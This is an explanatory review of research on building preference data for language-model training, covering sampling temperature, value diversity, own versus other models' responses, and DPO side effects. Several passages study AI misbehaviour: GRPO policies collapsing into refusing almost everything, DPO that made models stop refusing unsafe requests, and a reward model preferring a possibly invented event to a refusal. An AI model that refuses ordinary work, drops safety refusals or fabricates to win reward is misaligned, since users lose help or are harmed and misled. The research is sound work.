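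A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice 0. People's average scores centred near 0.5 in all five countries but varied widely from person to person. The countries differed little from one another, perhaps because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely at a temperature of 1. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was closer to one end of the dimension than the balanced response was. On the hand-labelled responses from the survey, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and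 survival values.

The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension. Only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both, and the other 59% scored below every model on at least one.

The main analysis excludes every choice of the default answer, so its results do not mean that 59% of people disliked the models' answers. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country stayed on the survival side. The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. If the prompts divided evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each would be an average of only about three choices, so part of the spread among people is chance, though chance would not push the models' scores into one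 corner.

### Why temperature did not help

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses, sampled at temperature 1, contained at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, 15% of sets contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

They also sampled at lower temperatures (0 and 0.5 according to the main text, 0 and 0.1 according to the appendix) and found no monotonic relation between temperature and the range of values. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has many equally likely secular ways to answer the message about loss, and one religious way. As in the earlier examples, the temperature applies to whole responses.

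| Probabilities at T = 1 | Religious reply at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 secular wordings at 4.8% each, one religious at 4% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 30 secular wordings at 3% each, one religious at 10% | 27.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% |

In the first row, the religious reply is about as likely as any single secular wording, but it is rare because there are many secular wordings. Raising the temperature therefore has little effect. In the second row, the religious reply is the most likely single response, and raising the temperature makes it rarer. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of individual responses more equal, so its effect on values depends on how many responses express each value.

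A pair gives no Fisher information about a feature that its two responses share. In 85% of the sets of four, none of the six possible pairs can show whether a labeller would choose a traditional answer over a secular one. Adding labellers would not change this, and adding samples would help only slowly. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, the remaining 15% of sets would imply a chance of about 4%, and a developer would need 23 samples per prompt to find a traditional response for 60% of prompts. If some prompts almost never draw a traditional response, even 23 would be too few.

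Sampling from several models adds less variety than one might expect from their number, because their default answers are so alike. When given the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x22B began all four of their samples with "Of course!" Most then asked what was on the user's mind. Zhang and colleagues call this similarity "algorithmic monoculture". They also cite other researchers who found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to prompts from Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users.

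### Asking one model for four different values

The models can write from other values when asked, so the researchers changed the request. They told a single model to write four responses in one output and to "represent diverse values", without naming the values. Independent samples do not influence each other, but in this method, called negatively correlated sampling, the model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so a secular first response makes another secular one less likely.

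The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction may make such responses more common overall, and it also spreads them more evenly across sets. Either effect could raise these shares. If a quarter of all responses were traditional, 68% of sets of four would include at least one under independent sampling, compared with 100% if the model wrote exactly one per set. The increases alone do not show how much each effect contributed.

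GPT-4o's four negatively correlated responses to the procrastination message show the change. One treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working on it for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. A labeller's choice among these reveals something about their attitude to work.

### Training on three versions of the same prompts

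To find out whether the wider range helps a policy learn, Zhang and colleagues used 5,463 training prompts from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which participants talked to models about their values. They prepared three sets of candidate responses, with four responses per prompt:

- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at a temperature of 1
- PRISM's original responses, which came from the dataset's own pool of 21 models at a temperature of 1
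- negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

GPT-4o labelled the responses. For each of the four values, it marked the response that best expressed that value as chosen and the other three as rejected. The researchers then tried to steer two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, towards each value. They used four methods: placing ten chosen responses in the policy's instructions, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the same fine-tuning followed by DPO, and the same fine-tuning followed by GRPO. All three datasets were off-policy for the 8B policy, so only the 70B policy ever trained on its own responses.

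The same judge compared each trained policy's answers to 608 held-out prompts with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means no overall shift towards the target value. The results for DPO were:

| Target value | Policy | One model, T = 1 (%) | 21 models, T = 1 (%) | One model, negatively correlated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
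| Traditional | 8B | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Traditional | 70B | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Self-expression | 70B | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Survival | 8B | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Survival | 70B | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |

The standard errors are at most 1.1 points, so these gaps are far larger than sampling noise. Across all four methods, negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was steering the 8B policy towards survival values through examples in its instructions, where negatively correlated sampling reached 42.8% and the responses from 21 models reached 49.4%.

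Drawing on 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, which a single model rarely expresses by default, but did little for the other two. The rejected response matters as much as the chosen one, as the secular-rational rows show. Ordinary samples contain plenty of secular answers, yet DPO on them hardly changed the policy because the rejected responses were mostly secular too. Negatively correlated sets also included traditional answers to reject.

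The DPO comparison has fewer confounds than the GRPO one. When the researchers used GRPO with the temperature-sampled data to steer policies towards traditional or survival values, the policies tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often set a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also limits how far a policy can shift towards the target. The stronger penalty probably explains part of the difference in those cases, but not all of it. With the same penalty, the 8B policy reached 82.7% for traditional values with negatively correlated data and 51.2% with one model's independent samples.

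The same judge labelled the data and scored the policies. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, its accuracy was 85.8% for the traditional and secular-rational dimension and 78.3% for the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main finding holds even if the judge labels values incorrectly, because policies trained on ordinary samples did not learn the judge's own preferences. They call the evidence for their method "comparatively weaker" because they tested it only on the two dimensions they had selected in advance.

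### Which preferences a dataset can measure

Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated. Labellers were instructed to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide over the same set of responses.

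*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check what such a dataset contains without deciding beforehand which features to look for. It distinguishes measurable preferences (the features on which the responses in a pair differ) from expressed preferences (the features that predict which response people choose).

Their method turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of that feature, and a second model tests the description on up to 300 other pairs. These steps need no labels, so a developer can compare sampling methods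 before paying anyone to judge the responses. To find the expressed preferences, the researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from each feature while controlling for length.

The method shows a difference between PRISM and Community Alignment, although both told their labellers to discuss something related to their values. In PRISM, responses differ mainly in style, tone and refusal, for example in whether they engage with a question about abortion. Responses in Community Alignment are fairly consistent in style and differ more in topic and values, such as whether they mention social justice or take an optimistic view. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the sampling. Using one model to write the responses also makes it less likely that labellers favour a value only because the model that expressed it writes better.

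This supports Zhang and colleagues' account with a different method, but it is not a controlled test, because the two datasets also differ in languages, participants and generators. The papers share an author, Smitha Milli.

Even when a preference dataset makes a value measurable, that value may not decide which response people choose. Some of the strong preferences expressed in Community Alignment have little to do with values. A direct, on-topic answer raises the predicted win rate by 36 points, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48. People also disagree most about the format. The model estimates that 18% of labellers prefer paragraphs.

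### Does asking for variety lower quality?

The variety prompt that Li and Khashabi tried led to a lower win rate (21.41%) than plain samples at a temperature of 1 (26.94%). When they read the responses, they found that most were varied but worse than ordinary samples.

Both methods make the samples negatively correlated, because the model can see its earlier responses as it writes the next. The studies differ in what they asked for and in how they judged the results:

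| | Li and Khashabi | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Differ from earlier responses, for example in tone, formality, strategy, judgement, conciseness or structure | Represent diverse values |
| Prompts | General instructions from UltraFeedback | Conversations about values from PRISM |
| Labeller | Reward model that scores general quality | GPT-4o, asked which response better expresses a given value |
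| Measure of success | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Closer to the value than the original model's answer |

If a reward model scores general quality, a change of tone or structure helps only if it improves the answer. A response that is too brief or asks for clarification of a clear prompt will usually be the rejected one. The policy then learns to avoid a response it would seldom have given without the special request. The value judge, by contrast, can prefer a clumsy traditional answer to an excellent secular one. A win rate of 81.2% for traditional values shows that the policy learned the value, but not that its answers remained helpful. The two results are compatible, and neither team measured the other's outcome.

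Asking for varied values may also make responses worse. In the survey, people in all five countries chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected by chance, even though the researchers had asked for all the responses to be equally short. The default usually expressed values similar to another option's, which should have split the vote between them, so people may have found it better in other ways.

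The request can also affect the wording of the responses. With ten negatively correlated examples in its instructions, the 8B policy began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". In the Community Alignment version of the request, Zhang and colleagues told the model to avoid such openings and to make each response self-contained.

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues doubt that this reflects indifference to the environment, since about three-quarters of the labellers describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the model brought up sustainability when it had little to do with the prompt. A policy trained on these pairs could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it. The dataset would also need prompts to which sustainability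 is relevant to show whether labellers dislike the value itself or just off-topic answers.

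## Training on the model's own responses or on other models', in two rounds

Besides choosing the temperature and prompts, a developer has to decide whether the policy itself should generate the responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) favours using the policy. The researchers compared supervised learning, reinforcement learning and contrastive methods such as DPO, both on small constructed problems and on language models. The best results came from methods that sample from the policy and that push down the probability of some responses. They argue this is because such methods move probability quickly from one kind of response to another, while methods that only imitate good responses do so slowly.

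Sun and colleagues found that self-generated data suit some policies much better than others.

### Two sources in four orders

The researchers trained three policies with DPO for two rounds each. In each round, the preference pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the policy as it stood at the start of that round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers made the self-generated pairs by sampling two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. PairRM, a small model that picks the better of two responses, labelled the pairs from both sources, replacing GPT-4's labels on the UltraFeedback pairs.

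The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Round one | Round two | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Zephyr (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Others' responses | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own responses | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Others' | Others' | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Others' | Own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own | Others' | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
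| Own | Own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

In round one, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models', while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from other models'. Phi-2 hardly changed with other models' responses and got worse with its own. At a win rate of 5%, the standard error on 805 prompts is up to about 0.8 points, so most of the differences between the Phi-2 results could be due to chance.

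The order of the two rounds mattered a great deal for Zephyr. Training on other models' responses and then on its own gave 33.28%, 11 points more than the reverse order. Zephyr's own responses differed between the two orders, because in the first it wrote them after a round on UltraFeedback had made it a much better model. Those responses added 12.51 points, compared with 5.58 for responses sampled from the original model.

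Two rounds of training on UltraFeedback look weak for Llama and Zephyr, but some of the shortfall may be because the second round apparently reused the first round's pairs. In round two, UltraFeedback added 8.52 points for Zephyr and 2.32 for Llama when the policy had not trained on it in round one, compared with 3.00 and 0.10 when it had.

### Pairs written by Llama for Zephyr

UltraFeedback responses come from models other than Zephyr, and they are more varied and often better than Zephyr's own. To separate these differences, Sun and colleagues built a third dataset in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses to every prompt and PairRM again chose between them. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but a single model wrote both responses, as in self-generated pairs.

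| Source of pairs | Zephyr's gain in round one (points) | Gain in round two, after UltraFeedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.58 | 12.51 |

Randomly picked Llama responses had a length-corrected win rate of 58.84% against UltraFeedback's chosen responses, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The Llama responses were therefore better on average, but in round one, training on them improved Zephyr no more than training on its own responses. In round two, training on them improved Zephyr more than training on UltraFeedback again.

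From these results, Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the "preference injection stage", the policy has learned too little about the labeller's preferences to find good responses by sampling, and it benefits most from diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning stage", it can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality ones. In their account, Llama started in the fine-tuning stage, Zephyr entered it after a round on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

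They measure diversity narrowly, as the average difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses during training. This difference varied widely for UltraFeedback pairs and stayed close to zero for Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own. But positive and negative differences cancel in the average, and longer responses have lower log-probabilities regardless of content. Successful training also widens the difference, so a wide difference may partly result from learning from the pairs.

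### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues also devised a test that a developer can run before training. For each of 2,000 prompts, the developer takes two of the policy's responses and two from the off-policy dataset, and the labeller compares each policy response with each off-policy one. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the recommendation is to train on them, and otherwise to train on the off-policy data. The test takes about 3.2% of the computation needed for one epoch of DPO, or one pass through the training data.

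The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy won at each point, with the source that gave the better result in the following round in brackets. (The paper's formula for this score gives the other models' share, but its algorithm and results fit only the policy's share.)

| Policy | At the start | After others' responses | After own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 (own) | 0.66 (own) | 0.69 (own) |
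| Zephyr | 0.40 (others') | 0.66 (own) | 0.58 (others') |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 (others') | 0.25 (others') | 0.23 (others') |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 (others') | 0.47 (others') | 0.38 (others') |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 (others') | 0.26 (others') | 0.24 (others') |

The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although in four of them, all with Phi-2 or Pythia, the two sources differed by less than 0.6 points.

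It failed on Zephyr after Zephyr had trained for a round on its own responses. PairRM preferred the policy's responses 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback then led to 22.22% and training on the policy's own responses to 19.16%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the responses, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones only 46% of the time. The 58% and the 46% can both be right, since PairRM also compared the policy's responses with UltraFeedback's rejected ones. Zephyr had also just trained on PairRM's choices and may have picked up features that PairRM overrates, which would inflate the 58%.

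The test failed more badly with SLiC-HF, a related training method that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama scored 0.66, which under the test meant it should train on its own responses. Doing so cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the difference between SLiC-HF and DPO, since DPO caused no such collapse. The test was right in the other eight SLiC-HF cases.

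The stages mostly restate the results. Sun and colleagues define a stage by which source works better, so saying that Phi-2 was in the injection stage doesn't explain why it did better with other models' responses. They also note that the same policy can be in different stages for different datasets or labellers, so the stage doesn't depend on the policy alone. The five policies also differ in size and earlier training. Llama, the only one that did better with its own responses from the start, was also the only one that had already been through preference training.

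The test, by contrast, makes a prediction that can turn out wrong. But it measures only whose responses the labeller prefers, whereas the hypothesis is that diversity matters most in the injection stage. PairRM preferred UltraFeedback's responses to Zephyr's, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's to UltraFeedback's best, so the test would probably have predicted better results from Llama's responses than from Zephyr's own. In round one, however, the two sources did equally well.

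### When the policy would almost never write the rejected response

A policy usually finds other models' text unlikely. Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities that their policies gave to their own responses and to UltraFeedback's, and the policy's own response was the more probable one in 84% to 97% of comparisons. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters. For one pair it is

∇loss = −β(1 − a) · [ ∇log πθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log πθ(y⁻ | x) ]

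Here a is the probability of the labeller's choice according to the policy's implied rewards. A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal force. This force fades as a rises from 0.5 towards 1. It fades slowly with the β of 0.01 that Sun and colleagues used. After training has widened the difference between the two log-probabilities by 100, the factor 1 − a has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.27.

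Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where the probability goes when training pushes a response down. Take one position in the rejected response, after the point where the two responses diverge, so that only the downward push acts there. Suppose for simplicity that training can change each token's score separately. A step of size s lowers the score of the rejected token by s(1 − π), where π is its probability. It raises the score of every other token by s times that token's own probability, so the likeliest token gains most. With four possible tokens and a deliberately large step of s = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

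| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30.0% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9.0% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of D frees less than one percentage point, but A gains more than eight. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the labeller never rejected. Lowering the probability of A, the policy's most likely response, raises the probabilities of B, C and D.

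Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a single prediction, the rejected token always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. The remaining tokens tend to lose more probability when the rejected token was already unlikely and when the policy already concentrated its probability on a few tokens. At the first token where two responses differ, the push toward the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one act on the same scores, so these side effects cancel. After that token, the policy predicts each response from different preceding text, and the side effects no longer cancel.

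To look for the effect in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs at a time from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response, paraphrases of both and several kinds of unrelated text all fell. At each position in the chosen response, they also recorded the log-probability of the policy's most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

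If unlikely rejected responses cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by first fine-tuning one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, and another on only the chosen ones. Before DPO, the model trained on both was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with the other whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 judged. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3. Both models used the same preference pairs, so the gain came from changing how likely the responses were under the policy.

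Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, found a similar advantage for likely responses in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. Side effects were mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 12%, and the probability of the best response peaked at about 60%. The researchers used a starting probability of 2% to represent off-policy text. They describe the lost probability as dispersing to responses outside the dataset. This could still be squeezing, because if all eight responses in the dataset started at 2%, the two outside it would share the remaining 84% and would also be the policy's most likely responses.

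Squeezing gives self-generated pairs an advantage, because the policy usually assigns high probability to rejected responses it wrote itself. It cannot explain Sun and colleagues' results for Zephyr, which gained most in round one from text to which it assigned low probability. They trained for one epoch per round, whereas the damage that Ren and Sutherland measured built up over eight. The downward push on rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates its effects from those of the upward push on chosen responses during DPO, and finds that it begins to shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

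### When the two responses are nearly alike

Self-generated pairs bring a different risk, because two samples from one policy are often similar. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable even though the DPO loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the chosen response drops to half its earlier probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the loss still falls.

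In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked it to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Both responses were a single token, so squeezing at later positions could not have caused the drop.

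The cause is how a model computes its scores. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary also has a list. A token's score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.2, −1). A step of that size changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. The policy now favours "No" over "Never" more strongly, as intended, but it has also shifted from "No" towards "Yes". This happens because the subtraction cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share, and "Never" has slightly more of it, so the disagreement number in the result is negative.

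For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the dot is the sum of products described above. Applied to the lists for "No" and "Never", the formula gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which is how much the score of "No" falls. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained models on groups of 512. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on how many edits turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

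Their largest experiment used self-generated data. They sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe requests and labelled refusals as better than answers. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, they used PairRM to pick the preferred one. The model already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For the smaller Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models also refused much less often on test prompts. Training made the models less likely to refuse in general, even though refusal was always preferred in pairs with one refusal and one answer.

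Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one answer. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. A human-labelled dataset of responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement.

This task is unusually vulnerable to harm from displacement because a refusal has a clear opposite. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement there may be harmless because probability moves to other responses that are about as good. This would fit Llama's gain of nearly ten points in Sun and colleagues' first round, where it also trained on pairs of its own samples.

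*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as two names for one effect, and traces it to the downward push, which enlarges errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The distinction is still useful when building a dataset because the remedies differ. Using rejected responses that are likely under the policy reduces squeezing, while the remedy for the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues studied is to use pairs whose two responses are clearly different.

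### Responses missing from the pairs

Both effects concern responses in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also considers responses outside it. The paper proves that, if responses do not influence each other, one DPO step raises the probability of a response when it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implied rewards predict, and lowers it when it wins fewer. The size of the change depends on this difference and on how often the response appears, so a response that never appears gets no update.

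At the first step, the implied rewards give each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. A mediocre response therefore gains probability if it is mostly compared with worse responses and loses it if it is mostly compared with better ones. When a weak policy supplies both responses, training can reinforce answers that would lose to almost anything in UltraFeedback, and it does not directly raise the probability of better answers that the policy never samples. Training on one response still affects others, because they share words and the model's parameters. Kim and colleagues observed that training on a response also raised the probability of others with a similar meaning, and they link likelihood displacement to such correlations.

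Zephyr's results are consistent with this. Its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 824 characters before preference training, 1,278 after a round on its own responses and 1,903 after a round on UltraFeedback. The win rates are corrected for length, but the lengths suggest that Zephyr learned from other models to give a fuller kind of answer that its own samples rarely contained.

Coverage is how well the sampled responses represent those that the best policy would give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains why repeated rounds of self-generation can improve it. If the developer samples every response from the starting policy, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is larger when coverage is worse, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. If the developer instead trains on a first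 batch of roughly C comparisons and samples the next batch from the new policy, that batch is more informative because the new policy is closer to the best one and its samples have better coverage. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. If that factor were one half, three further rounds would cut the error to an eighth, while sampling only from the starting policy would take 64 times the data to do the same.

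The proof assumes that the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy's scores are weighted sums of known features. It treats each response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens. It also requires each batch to be larger than a threshold that depends on coverage, so if a policy hardly ever writes a good response, the first batch may have to be impractically large. The paper also proposes a sampler that selects especially informative comparisons. With this sampler, training is guaranteed to converge in two rounds under similar assumptions, without the dependence on coverage.

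This theory compares fresh samples from an improving policy with a fixed set of samples from the starting one. It doesn't address whether a weak policy should begin with its own responses or those of better models, the choice that made the largest difference for Zephyr. Llama's results are consistent with the theory, with a first round on its own responses adding 9.45 points and a second adding 10.48. Zephyr gained about 5.5 points in each of two consecutive rounds on its own responses, but more than twice that in a single such round after training on UltraFeedback.

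## Mixing the policy's responses with other models' responses

A developer who has both self-generated and off-policy pairs can use them in the same training round. Li and Khashabi's SimpleMix takes half the pairs from each source and runs ordinary DPO on the combined dataset. Other methods mix the sources within a single response or a single pair.

### Where each source helped

Li and Khashabi first compared the two sources separately, training two 8-billion-parameter policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 with only supervised fine-tuning. The off-policy data contained two responses from other models to each UltraFeedback prompt. The same reward model labelled both sources, and every run used the same number of pairs, one epoch and the same DPO settings. Earlier studies had often compared DPO on existing data with reinforcement learning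 on the policy's own samples, which changes the algorithm as well as the data.

They expected self-generated data to help most on questions with a correct answer. To check this, they had GPT-4o mini sort the AlpacaEval prompts into 16 categories, and they compared win rates in four of them. For Llama, the differences were:

| Category | Win rate with own responses minus win rate with others' (points) |
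|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.72 |
| Coding | +7.02 |
| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Recommendations | −3.29 |

The advantage in mathematics and coding did not grow with answer length, so length does not seem to explain it. A likelier reason is that one policy's attempts at a mathematics problem often include both a correct and an incorrect answer, which gives the labeller a clear difference to judge. Good stories and recommendations can take many forms, and one policy's samples may cover few of them.

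These differences are uncertain because each category contains few prompts. An even split of the 805 prompts would put about 50 in each category, where a win rate near 27% would have a standard error of about 6 points. Using the same prompts for both policies makes the comparison more precise, but the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### Half the pairs from each source

The main experiment also used a second dataset, HelpSteer2, whose responses come from several models and from human writers. The length-controlled win rates were:

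| Training data | Tülu, UltraFeedback (%) | Tülu, HelpSteer2 (%) | Llama, UltraFeedback (%) | Llama, HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Others' responses | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| Own responses | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| Half from each | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

The mixture won in all four settings and had the highest average on the eight benchmarks each time. Its lead was 1.5 points for Llama on UltraFeedback, which is about one standard error, but more than five points for Tülu on both datasets. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, which matches only the Tülu results. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 points.

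For Tülu on UltraFeedback, about half of the mixture's lead in the benchmark average comes from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. Training on either source alone lowered the MMLU score from 63.7 to below 59, while training on the mixture left it at 63.6. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which did not occur with HelpSteer2 or with Llama.

Li and Khashabi then varied the share of self-generated pairs while keeping the total constant. An even split did best for both policies. Li and Khashabi attribute this to the complementary strengths of the two sources, but mixing must do more than average those strengths, because the mixed policy scored higher than policies trained on either source alone.

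Judging by Fisher information, a mixture can estimate the labeller's preferences better than either self-generated pairs or other models' pairs alone. Suppose self-generated pairs differ only in correctness, and other models' pairs differ only in style. A dataset of 60,000 self-generated pairs then can't be used to estimate the labeller's taste in style. Replacing half of them with other models' pairs makes that estimate possible, and increases the standard error of the correctness estimate by only 41%. If both kinds of pair are equally informative, an even split gives the smallest total variance. Real pairs overlap in the features they compare, so the benefit would be smaller.

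Mixing also changes the quality of the responses. The mixture's responses had a mean reward of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for the policy's own samples at a temperature of 1 in Li and Khashabi's temperature experiment. The mixture's advantage may therefore come from better responses, more varied responses, or both.

The other models' responses probably do not account for the whole difference in reward. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts with the same reward model, and the best response to each prompt averaged −0.93. If the other models' half of the mixture averaged no more than that, the policy's half averaged at least −5.85. The policy's responses in the main experiment were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p truncation, which may explain why they scored so much higher than the samples at a temperature of 1.

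Average quality is a weaker explanation for the main results. A mixture of random halves of two datasets has an average reward between those of the full datasets, yet training on the mixture worked better than training on either full dataset.

Quality matters in choosing which off-policy pairs to keep. Li and Khashabi trained Llama on 10% to 50% of UltraFeedback, selecting pairs by one of four criteria: the highest total reward, the highest probability under the policy, the largest quality gap between the two responses, or the least similarity between them. Total reward worked best at every size except 50%. They then mixed the top 40% of pairs by total reward with an equal number of self-generated pairs, which improved on the unfiltered mixture.

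### A stronger model's opening, continued by the policy

InCo-DPO, the method behind Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment, combines text from two models within each response. For both responses in a pair, a stronger model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in most tests) writes the first few tokens and the policy writes the rest.

A response's opening can determine its whole approach. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a specific event. The policy refused when it wrote the whole response, but when given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail. The reward model scored the description higher than the refusal, even though the policy may have invented the event.

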